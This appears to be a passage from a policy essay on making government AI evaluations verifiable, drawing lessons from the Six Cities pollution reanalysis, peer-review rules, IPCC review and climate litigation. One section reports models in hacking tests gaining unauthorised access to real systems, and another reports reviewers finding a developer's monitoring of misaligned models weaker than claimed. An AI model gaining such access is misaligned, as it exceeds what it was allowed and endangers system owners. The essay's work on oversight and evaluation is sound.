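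Evaluators must keep dangerous content from most people as well as from models, so a reviewer needs secure facilities and the right expertise. Some of it becomes safe with time, such as attacks on bugs that developers have since fixed, but instructions for making a biological weapon will be as dangerous in ten years as now.

Trade secrets usually belong to the developer, so CAISI may have no right to show them to anyone. A reviewer can't work for a rival company. The developer may be tempted to call embarrassing material secret, so someone else should check what it has withheld and why.

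Personal data matter most in studies of uplift, in which volunteers attempt tasks with and without a model's help. Removing the volunteers' names may not be enough, because a few details about someone's job and education can identify them. The evaluator also can't waive its promise of confidentiality to the volunteers. But it can let outside analysts work with the data under the same promise, as Harvard University did in response to a long dispute over air pollution.

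### The Six Cities dispute

In 1993, researchers at Harvard published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, where the air contained 18.6 fewer micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. A 1995 study of 552,138 adults for the American Cancer Society found a difference of 17% over a wider range of 24.5 micrograms. If risk rises by the same proportion with each microgram, the two results are equivalent to increases of about 13% and 7% for every 10 micrograms.

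The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data. Some critics suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise. Others argued that anything produced with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality and had obtained death records under similar agreements.

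In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis, and the ACS later made the same request. HEI typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so neither side could easily claim that it worked for the other. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the process in detail.

HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts and excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies. The panel heard from critics and the original researchers at a workshop, then invited teams to apply. Thirteen teams applied, and the panel checked them for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or research meant to support a position on the new limits. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

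In March 1998 everyone involved signed a data agreement. Krewski's team had to use a secure computing facility, could not pass on the original data without written consent, and had to return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis. HEI presented the plan for public comment that April and promised to publish every method and result.

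A separate team first audited a sample of the original records. It found a few mistakes in how the original researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them did not materially change the results. Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations. In the table, a ratio of 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher at the more polluted end of the range.

| Study | Original mortality ratio | Reanalysed mortality ratio |
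|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

In the second part, the team changed the methods to see whether the findings would hold. Adding exercise, lung function and marital status to the analysis made little difference. In the Six Cities data, the link between particles and deaths became much weaker, though still statistically significant, once the team accounted for the fall in pollution over the years. In the ACS data, the link weakened when the team accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities or added sulphur dioxide. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

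HEI concluded that the original findings held but that more than one pollutant might be responsible, so the reanalysis was useful to Harvard's critics too. Recomputing the original ratios alone would not have shown how much sulphur dioxide mattered.

The reanalysis used the same participants, so it could not repair bad data. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* objected that 70,000 volunteers had collected the ACS data by questioning friends, relatives and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. That is a fair criticism that only a new study could answer. The statistical argument also continued. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012), a later follow-up of the Six Cities participants, noted objections that the risk might not rise in a straight line with pollution. But after the reanalysis, it was no longer plausible to claim that Harvard's figures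 did not follow from its data.

### Two attempts to force disclosure

Before the reanalysis was finished, Congress directed the White House budget office to open data from federally funded research to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added this provision, known as the Shelby Amendment, to a spending law for the 1999 fiscal year. The office wrote the detailed rule in 1999 and considerably narrowed the amendment's scope. The amendment covers grants to universities, hospitals and other non-profit organisations, and applies only if the government used the published findings to develop an action with the force of law. The rule excludes trade secrets and private medical information.

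It would therefore do little to help someone who doubts an AI evaluation. CAISI's staff run most of their tests themselves, without a grant, and a report such as the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro does not have the force of law.

The EPA tried another approach with a new rule on 6 January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. Researchers could keep their data private, but if a study of how exposure affects health was "pivotal" to a major regulation or to influential scientific information, the agency would give it "lesser consideration" unless the public could get the underlying data. The rule exempted confidential data if the EPA could examine them under restricted access that was good enough for independent validation.

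A reasonable case for such a rule is that the EPA's regulations can cost companies a great deal, so the companies should be able to check the science behind them, and a penalty gives researchers a reason to share their data. The EPA called the rule crucial for confidence in its decisions. Its administrator, Andrew Wheeler, said the rule would not automatically exclude studies like Six Cities.

*The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, argued that the EPA would still have avoided such studies, because officials would have had to justify using them in writing and risk a lawsuit. The exemption for restricted access answers part of this objection, but researchers could use it only if they opened their data to the agency, which an old promise of confidentiality might not allow. The rule also treated public access as a sign of quality, yet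 the reanalysis gave much better reason to trust the Six Cities result without making the health records any less private.

The courts never settled that argument. Environmental groups sued in Montana, and on 27 January 2021 Chief Judge Brian Morris found that the rule was substantive because it limited which research the agency could consider. The EPA had issued it under a power to manage its internal affairs, which does not extend to substantive rules. The EPA, by then under President Biden, asked the court to vacate the rule, and Morris granted the unopposed request on 1 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Kills Trump ‘Secret Science’ Rule in Win for Biden EPA* (2021).

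A fixed penalty for private data would work even worse for AI tests. It would push officials towards public benchmarks, where memorised answers can raise a model's score, and away from private ones such as PortBench, which produced one of the widest gaps in the V4 Pro evaluation. It makes more sense to discount a private result until someone independent has checked it. There are at least five ways to arrange such a check.

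### An independent custodian

A custodian is an organisation that holds the tasks and records, and runs tests for others. The ARC Prize Foundation already does part of this job for the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If a developer disputed its score, the custodian could re-run the test without showing the developer the tasks. It could also keep the original transcripts so the evaluator couldn't later alter or lose them.

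A matching re-run would rule out a fluke or an unreported setting, but not faulty checks. To find those, the custodian has to let someone read the tasks and transcripts, or employ people who can judge them.

The custodian may also have its own interests. Scale AI, which holds the private DualChem questions, also sells AI tests to businesses. The federally funded research centres that Liu proposed as assessors would be better custodians.

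Leaks are harder to prevent when the model is closed. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives every prompt in the test. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts, but the custodian can't easily tell whether it has complied. A developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them.

The custodian also needs all the records, including those the evaluator considers irrelevant. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. If the scaffold had sent every transcript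 to a custodian as soon as each run ended, the search would not have depended on staff remembering where the transcripts were.

### Reviewers under confidentiality

The evaluator can instead show the private material to a few outsiders who promise not to reveal it. This is the closest equivalent to the Six Cities reanalysis. It is also the best way to find unexpected faults, because the reviewers can read whatever looks odd. In the calendar example, they could notice that the checks had rejected a correct repair because of its date format.

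Outsiders must then trust the reviewers' judgement, and a finding based on secret evidence can be very different from one based on the public version. The reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, are an example. The report concerns a developer's own claims, but a reviewer of a government evaluation would face the same problem.

In the public report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.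 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The conclusion still held with the withheld examples included, but they suggested it would hold for less time. A reader of the public report might have expected good monitoring to keep the risk low as models improved, but someone who had seen the internal version would expect the risk to rise.

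The reviewers saw the report but not the records behind it, so they could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen its examples fairly. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because METR was free to tell them.

METR had much more access for two further reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from AI-driven research were low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

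Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the wording of the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, much as CAISI did when it gave no range for DeepSeek's eight-month lag.

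In the other November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not publish this evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. CAISI should give its own reviewers at least these rights, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a report leaves out crucial evidence.

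SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small for the job and unable to stop the company from ending its access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Its later criticism of Anthropic is evidence that these ties do not dictate its conclusions. The concern about access is more serious, because a reviewer that can lose access has a reason to soften its criticism.

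HEI's process dealt with both problems better. A body that both sides helped to fund chose the analysts, and a contract set out their access for the whole project. But the process took more than three years from Harvard's request to the final report. After that long, a ranking of AI models would be useless to anyone choosing a model. CAISI should therefore appoint reviewers and agree on their access before it runs a test, so they can start as soon as someone disputes the result.

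### Publishing a sample or retired tasks

If contamination is the only concern, an evaluator can publish part of a benchmark and keep using the rest. Readers can then see what the tasks are like and whether the checks are fair. With the transcripts for those tasks, they can also look for mistakes in the scores.

Even a small sample can reveal a common fault. In the earlier example, 24 of model A's 84 recorded failures were really correct repairs. If the evaluator publishes n tasks at random from a group of N, of which k have the fault, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty task is:

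1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tasks from N. A random sample of 20 from the 200 tasks would have a 93% chance of including at least one of the 24 wrongly rejected repairs. A random sample of only ten from A's 84 recorded failures would have a 97% chance. Rare faults are much easier to miss. If only two of the 200 tasks were faulty, a sample of 20 would have a 19% chance of including at least one.

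These figures hold only if the sample is random and the reader recognises the fault. An evaluator who picks the sample could choose the cleanest tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Once published, the tasks can also no longer serve as a private test, and they may help developers train on similar ones.

An evaluator can publish all of a benchmark after retiring it. CAISI could release the PortBench tasks and transcripts once it had built a successor, and outsiders could then examine every PortBench score it had reported. Corrections might come years after officials had acted on a wrong result. CAISI should announce the retirement date when it first uses a benchmark, so that it can't keep an embarrassing one private indefinitely.

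### Committing to a test set in advance

An evaluator can use a hash function to prove that it did not change a private test after seeing the results. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 256 ones and zeros. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

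Before the test, the evaluator joins the task file T to a long random string r and publishes the fingerprint:

h = SHA-256(r ∥ T)

The symbol ∥ means that one is placed after the other. Without the random string, outsiders could guess a short file, such as a list of multiple-choice answers, and confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint. Later, the evaluator gives r and T to a reviewer, or publishes them when it retires the benchmark. Anyone who has both can compute the fingerprint and compare it with h.

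The evaluator can also commit to each task separately. It takes a fingerprint of each task together with a different random string, then combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, repeating this until only one is left, which it publishes. For a benchmark of 200 tasks, it can then prove that any single task was in the original set by revealing that task, its random string and eight other fingerprints, while keeping the other 199 tasks secret.

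This also solves the problem of biased samples. The evaluator first publishes the fingerprint, then uses a number that nobody controls, such as the result of the next national lottery draw, to decide which tasks to release. If it also publishes a fingerprint of the transcripts as soon as the runs end, it can't replace a bad one unnoticed before the draw.

Publishing a fingerprint of CAISI's list of benchmarks for V4 Pro would have created the dated public record that the evaluation lacked. It would have taken almost no effort and would not have revealed which benchmarks CAISI planned to use.

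A commitment does not show that the tasks are good, because faulty checks and tasks that have already leaked to a developer also produce valid fingerprints. An evaluator could also cheat by committing to many test sets and revealing only the one whose result it prefers. If two models are equally good, each has an even chance of winning on any one set, ignoring ties. With ten independent sets, the chance that the evaluator's preferred model wins at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. To prevent this, the evaluator should number its commitments in a public register and account for each one, including tests it abandoned.

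### Remote queries on protected data

An evaluator can let a reviewer run calculations on private records without handing the records over. On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluations whose data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential because of intellectual property, data protection or national security. According to ExecutiveGov, the partners will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it.

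In a typical arrangement, the owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives the outsider invented data with the same structure. The outsider writes a program, tests it on the invented data and submits it. If the owner approves, the program runs on the real data and the outsider receives only the answer.

An outsider could use such a system to refit CAISI's scores for V4 Pro with every benchmark weighted equally, or without ARC-AGI-2, and see how the eight-month lag changes. The PortBench tasks would stay private. The system would also suit uplift studies, because an analyst could compare groups of volunteers without reading anyone's records. NIST expects the research to help measure AI's effects on workers' productivity, where personal data are likely to be a common obstacle.

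The answer depends on the server's records being complete and accurate. If CAISI had accidentally left out some failed runs, every query would repeat the error. If CAISI published a commitment to the full set of records when the tests ended, a reviewer could check that nothing was missing from the server. Outsiders would still have trouble finding faults they did not think to ask about. For example, someone who can request only totals would never come across the correct repair with the unexpected date format.

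Queries can also reveal more than the owner intended. Suppose an outsider asks for a model's average score on all 200 tasks and gets 58.0%, which is 116 passes. The outsider then asks for the average without task 37 and gets 57.8%, which is 115 passes out of 199, so the model must have passed task 37. This is harmless if the evaluator is willing to publish task-level results, but the same method could reveal how one volunteer performed in an uplift study. The owner can limit the number of queries or add small random errors to the answers, but both make the check less precise.

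The agreement covers research on methods, and NIST did not announce a service that outside critics could use. If CAISI builds one, it shouldn't be the only body that approves queries, because it could refuse those most likely to expose a mistake. A custodian could decide on queries and publish every refusal with its reason.

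## Review before publication: what climate assessments show

Confidential reviewers, or researchers using remote queries, may find a mistake only after officials have acted on it. Peer review before publication, in which specialists who did not write a draft criticise it, gives an agency the chance to fix the mistake first. Climate science is a good test of how well this works, because governments have reviewed it unusually heavily and opponents have searched the results for errors.

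### The Peer Review Bulletin

Until 2005, each US agency decided for itself which documents needed peer review. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed common rules in September 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005), this first draft covered almost any study a regulator might use. OMB narrowed it after two rounds of public comment. The final version, OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), has two tiers.

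The lower tier is influential scientific information, a term that has much the same meaning here as in the information-quality guidelines. An agency must have this information reviewed before publication but can choose the method, such as asking a few experts for letters or convening a panel.

The upper tier is for highly influential scientific assessments. An assessment evaluates a body of knowledge, typically by combining several sources of data or by using expert judgement where the data are uncertain. It is highly influential if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies.

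| Rule | Influential information | Highly influential assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agency's own scientists review it? | Yes, if they did not work on it | No, unless hired only for the review |
| Can the same reviewer serve repeatedly? | Yes, though OMB encourages rotation | Only if the reviewer is essential |
| Must the public have a chance to comment? | No | Yes, where feasible and appropriate |
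| Must the agency publish the reviewers' names and report? | Yes | Yes, with their credentials and instructions |
| Must the agency reply to the reviewers in writing? | No | Yes, and it must publish the reply |

Agencies must follow or adapt the National Academy of Sciences' conflict-of-interest policy when they select outside reviewers. They look at each reviewer's investments, employers, consulting work and grants. A research grant won in open competition is usually acceptable, but a consulting contract with the agency may not be. An agency can still use someone with a conflict if it can't get the expertise elsewhere, though it should consider disclosing the conflict. This exception could become the norm in AI, because many of the people who know most about testing models work or have worked for developers.

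Reviewers judge technical questions and leave policy to the agency. They can say whether a margin of error is correct, but not how much uncertainty the government should accept. The agency does not have to follow their advice. It also cannot replace peer review with public comment, because the best-qualified experts may not comment.

The bulletin lists "technology assessments" among its examples, and OMB noted that the government's description of a technology can affect its commercial success. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used a statistical model to combine 16 benchmarks into an estimate of a politically sensitive lag, so there is a good case for putting it in the upper tier. But NIST maintains that it produces no influential scientific information, which would exclude the evaluation from both tiers.

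Even if NIST changed its position, the bulletin exempts urgent health and safety findings and some national security and foreign affairs information. An agency head can also waive the rules for a compelling reason, and nobody can enforce them in court.

With OMB's approval, an agency may also use a different procedure. One of OMB's examples was to commission the Health Effects Institute, which had organised the Six Cities reanalysis. In another, a large science agency without significant regulatory duties could have scientists from one part of the agency review another part's work. The agency's head would have to confirm in writing that the reviewers had no role in the work and no management or policy responsibility. OMB had the National Institutes of Health in mind, but this procedure would also suit NIST well, which could ask OMB to let its own statisticians review CAISI's reports.

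### How the IPCC reviews its reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, assesses published research for the world's governments. Governments approve an outline and nominate authors, who write the chapters without government involvement until the review.

IPCC authors send their first draft to outside experts. Under an older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* of its reports, experts normally had eight weeks to comment, and always at least six. A second draft goes to both experts and governments. The authors then prepare the final chapters and a short summary for policymakers.

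Each chapter has two to four review editors, according to the IPCC (2024). They check that the authors properly consider comments and that the text reflects genuine scientific disagreements, but they do not help write the report. *IPCC Process* explains that the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies along with the finished report. Readers can therefore check whether the authors ignored an objection.

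At the end, government delegates approve the summary line by line, while the authors check that it still agrees with the chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole without rewriting them. Because approval requires consensus, a few determined governments can hold up a sentence. *Governmental Approval* reports that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel". *Politics of Approval* describes how sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches, the news and international negotiations, which is why the wording matters to governments.

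Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later. It also lets politicians weaken or remove accurate statements they dislike, and the authors may then have to adjust the chapters to match the changed summary.

The process takes years. The IPCC chose authors for its fifth assessment in June 2010 and planned to publish the first volume's summary in September 2013. Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors and 50 review editors for that volume alone.

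### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 assessment still contained a serious mistake. Its chapter on Asia said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The authors cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article. No peer-reviewed study supported that date.

According to the next sentence, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, so the passage contradicted itself. The figure of 500,000 was also many times the glaciers' real area.

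The mistake was published even though reviewers had noticed problems. One pointed out the contradiction, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors did not correct the mistake, and the review editors did not make them. The date never appeared in the summary for policymakers, so it was not part of the delegates' line-by-line review. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and said the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

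The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to examine its procedures. In August 2010 the council recommended that review editors do more to ensure that authors answered important comments, and that authors concentrate on the most significant objections instead of spending equal effort on every one. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy and closer control of sources that had not been peer reviewed.

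In response, the IPCC (2011) made decisions about the review process and the sessions that approve the summaries. The IPCC (2018) procedures also include a protocol for handling possible errors in published reports and generally rule out newspapers and magazines as scientific sources.

The reform most relevant to the glacier error was to strengthen the review editors, who can insist that authors answer objections. The authors had already received the objections they needed, so more reviewers would not have helped much. More rules would not necessarily have prevented the error either, since the IPCC's earlier procedures already had an annex on sources without peer review, but nobody enforced it in this case.

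### The 2009 endangerment finding

In December 2009 the EPA determined that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limiting emissions from new vehicles. The agency summarised the evidence in a technical support document, which relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council.

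Twelve federal climate scientists, one of them from the EPA, reviewed the document at three stages. The agency did not publish their comments or its replies, and it kept no record of how it had responded to comments on the last two versions.

A senator asked the EPA's Office of Inspector General to investigate. The office's *Procedural Review of EPA's Greenhouse Gases Endangerment Finding Data Quality Processes* (2011) concluded that the document belonged in the bulletin's upper tier but had not received the review that tier requires. The inspector general reasoned that the EPA had weighed the evidence by deciding which studies and conclusions to include. The EPA replied that it had only summarised science that others had already reviewed.

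OMB first told the inspector general that, in general, a summary of the state of the science would count as an assessment. After the EPA asked to discuss the case, OMB said the EPA had reasonably placed this document outside the upper tier.

The inspector general had the better argument about summaries, because leaving out inconvenient studies can change a conclusion even if the remaining studies are all sound. But the main sources had already gone through extensive review, and the EPA had answered public comments in 11 volumes, so a major error was less likely than the missing paperwork suggests. The inspector general did not assess whether the science was right, but found that the EPA had met the legal requirements for making the rule.

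*U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Response to Final OIG Report* (Anastas, Goo and McCarthy, 2012) disputed many of the findings but described several planned changes. The EPA would clarify its peer review handbook, which wrongly suggested that earlier reviews could exempt an upper-tier assessment from a new review. It would also remind its offices to state in each rule whether influential science supported the rule and whether they had obtained a peer review.

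Much of this dispute was avoidable, because the EPA had never stated which tier the document was in. The bulletin requires agencies to post a list of forthcoming influential documents, with each one's expected tier and review plan, and to let the public comment on the plans. CAISI could do the same for each series of evaluations before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which developer will look bad in the results.

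### The Climate Working Group

In March 2025 the Department of Energy formed a Climate Working Group to write a new review of climate science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five members, who had all disputed parts of mainstream climate research. They gave their report to the EPA in May, but the public did not see it until July, when the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding.

The group had worked in secret until then. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged in its lawsuit that one member had told the New York Times in early July only that he was an "unpaid person" available to the department if needed.

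Internal emails quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) show how closely the work followed the EPA's plans. In April 2025 an Energy Department appointee told the group's members that their task was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that the EPA's team wanted the document to be "DOE-branded". Days later the appointee was waiting for a new "interim/rushed" deadline from the EPA. The fund was suing the government and chose which emails to highlight, but these leave little doubt that a planned decision set the subject and the timetable.

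Commissioning dissenters was not itself a mistake. The bulletin notes that reviewers with competing views can make a review sharper, and the department said it wanted to bring "clarity and balance" to the subject. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, ranks the members among the top people in their field. But five authors with similar views needed outside critics more than most authors do. Some federal employees commented on the draft before publication, and the government withheld their names until a court ordered it to disclose them.

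The most thorough review came afterwards, when the Energy Department invited public comments. More than 85 climate scientists submitted a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the group of misrepresenting research and selecting evidence to suit its conclusions. By then the EPA had cited the report 22 times in its proposal.

The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, published their own study in September 2025. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence had since reinforced it. Their study tested the overall message of the working group's report but did not go through it point by point, so the details were covered only in the rebuttal. The study took only about six weeks, which shows that an organisation with established procedures and a ready supply of experts can work quickly.

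### What the court decided

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies. The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* describes the law's purpose as preventing secret or biased influence while letting agencies use outside expertise. An agency must disclose such a group, balance its membership, and open its meetings and records to the public.

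The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The government argued that the act did not apply because the group had met only to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young rejected this on 17 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). But he declined a preliminary injunction because the two organisations had been able to comment on the report and could challenge any later decision that relied on it, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* explains.

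The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Court Orders Trump Administration to Release Records of Secret Group* reports that by early January 2026 the government had stopped contesting the claims against the Energy Department, though it reserved its right to appeal. On 23 January Young ordered the government to release 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of the draft's reviewers. On 30 January he entered a judgment that the act applied to the group and that the department had violated it.

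The judgment came too late to improve the report. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the release of the records a sufficient remedy, and that he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the act. He did not rule on the science or order the department to withdraw the report.

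The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026. States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court. In a July motion, which Menton quotes, they said the EPA had relied on the working group's report in its proposal but "purported to eschew reliance" on it in the final rule. The EPA justified the repeal partly by arguing that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. The challengers said the agency now supported this argument with a new analysis whose methods and data it had not previously disclosed.

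If the challengers' account is right, their objection is serious, because commenters had spent their time criticising a report that the EPA then replaced with an analysis they had never seen. Menton called the objection trivial and saw the motion as a delaying tactic, and delay may well suit the challengers. According to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), the court declined in April to schedule the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. The case was still pending in August.

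### Reviewing the methods first

CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. A single round of expert review at the IPCC normally takes eight weeks. Most of the review of an AI evaluation therefore has to happen before the model arrives.

OMB recommended reviewing the choice of data and models before an agency spends money on the analysis. In its exemption for urgent health and safety findings, OMB gives the example of a clinical trial that experts reviewed before it began. Most AI evaluations would not qualify for the exemption, but the same reasoning applies. If reviewers have already examined the benchmarks, scoring rules, weights and statistical model, they have much less to check once the results come in.

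Early review also protects against bias, because reviewers who see only the plan have to decide on the merits. A reviewer who already knows that ARC-AGI-2 was one of DeepSeek's weakest benchmarks may find it hard to judge whether it deserves a fifth of the weight.

CAISI could reuse an approved plan and ask reviewers to check only the changes. When it replaced ARC-AGI-2 in July, for example, a reviewer could have asked it to report China's lag under both the old and new benchmarks, so that readers could tell real progress from the effect of changing the test.

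Reviewers can't find every problem by reviewing the plan, because a sound plan can still lead to checks that reject correct answers. They would also need a few days with the results to read a random sample of failures, confirm that the evaluators followed the plan and compare the conclusions with the numbers.

If officials can't wait even that long, CAISI could publish the result, state clearly that the review is unfinished, and give a date for its completion. The bulletin already lets an agency head defer a review for a compelling reason, as long as it takes place as soon as practicable.

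### Reviewers who are ready to start

Finding reviewers and checking them for conflicts of interest can take longer than reading a short report. CAISI should therefore keep a pool of perhaps 30 people who have already disclosed their interests and, if necessary, obtained security clearances. It could choose three or four for each evaluation and rotate them, as the bulletin recommends.

A small group of reviewers can be enough. If each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular fault and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three notices it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With six, it is 95%. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so a statistician, a security specialist and someone who builds scaffolds would probably do better than three statisticians.

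CAISI should also appoint a review editor from outside its own staff for each evaluation. The editor would decide which objections are important enough to need a written answer before publication. The Himalayan passage should have had an editor with this power. To keep the editor from blocking inconvenient findings, CAISI could publish over the editor's objection, but it would have to publish the objection too.

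If outside reviewers from such a pool meet and give CAISI joint advice, they would probably count as an advisory committee under the Advisory Committee Act. CAISI would then have to disclose the committee, balance its membership and open its records, although it could close meetings on classified or commercially confidential matters. Separate letters from individual reviewers generally fall outside the act and are quicker to obtain. CAISI should still publish the letters and the reviewers' names, because the act's purpose applies equally to them.

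### Comment without a veto

Developers often know things about their models that evaluators need to know. For example, Z.ai's recommended prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. A developer could also spot the wrong numerical format or a checker that rejects valid answers. CAISI should send every developer the settings and draft findings that concern its model and allow a short, fixed time for comments, perhaps two working days for an urgent test and ten for an ordinary one.

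The IPCC's second round of review is a good model for reviewing AI evaluations before publication. Governments can object to any part of the draft, but the authors decide what to change, and anyone can later read the objections and replies. Developers should not have the power to approve the text, as governments do with the IPCC's summary, because a developer that can refuse approval can also bargain over the wording. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its risk report, and a government evaluator has no good reason to accept such a condition.

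Chinese and American developers should get the same documents and deadline. CAISI has agreements with several American companies, which gives them more chances to correct a mistake in private. If only American companies can comment, CAISI will correct errors that lower American scores more often than errors that lower Chinese ones, and the measured gap will grow even if its staff are impartial.

The main drawback is that a developer may leak the draft or publish its defence before the evaluation comes out. It may also release an improved version of the model and call the finding outdated. CAISI can reduce these problems by naming the exact version it tested and keeping the comment period short. Under the bulletin, sending out a draft for peer review does not count as publishing it if the draft carries a disclaimer, so CAISI could put a similar disclaimer on the drafts it sends to developers.

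### Separating the finding from the announcement

The IPCC lets governments approve its summary but leaves the scientific chapters mainly to the authors. The separation is imperfect, but anyone who thinks diplomats weakened the summary can compare it with the chapters.

CAISI should keep the separation but drop the political approval. At the IPCC, governments with opposing interests watch one another, so if an exaggeration pleases one delegation, another will usually object. When a single administration edits a summary comparing American and Chinese models, nobody represents the other side.

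The evaluators should therefore sign and publish the technical report themselves, and state its main findings and uncertainties in plain language. Officials could issue their own announcement, as Lutnick did for DeepSeek in 2025, but not before the report is published. The evaluators should check each factual claim in the announcement against the report before officials release it, and should have the right to publish a correction.

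This would also protect officials who want to draw a strong conclusion. A Commerce Secretary may reasonably decide that even a small security risk justifies avoiding a foreign model. If the announcement presents this as a policy judgement, critics can dispute it without attacking the test, and the evaluators do not have to defend a claim they never made.

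## From test result to judgement of risk: what toxicology shows

Officials can draw the wrong conclusion from an AI evaluation even when reviewers have confirmed every figure in it. A model might break into the same test program in every run by every team, yet its release might lead to no additional crime. Toxicologists face the same problem when a substance causes tumours in rats and a regulator must decide whether farmers may spray it. They split this judgement into parts. Disputes over the weedkiller glyphosate and the industrial chemical formaldehyde show that scientists can agree about what a test found and still disagree about the danger.

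### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm. Exposure is how much of a substance people come into contact with, how often and for how long. The dose-response relationship is how the harm changes as the dose rises. Risk is the chance that particular people will suffer a particular harm at the exposure they have. Drain cleaner is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and in an open bottle on the floor, but the open bottle is a much greater risk to a toddler.

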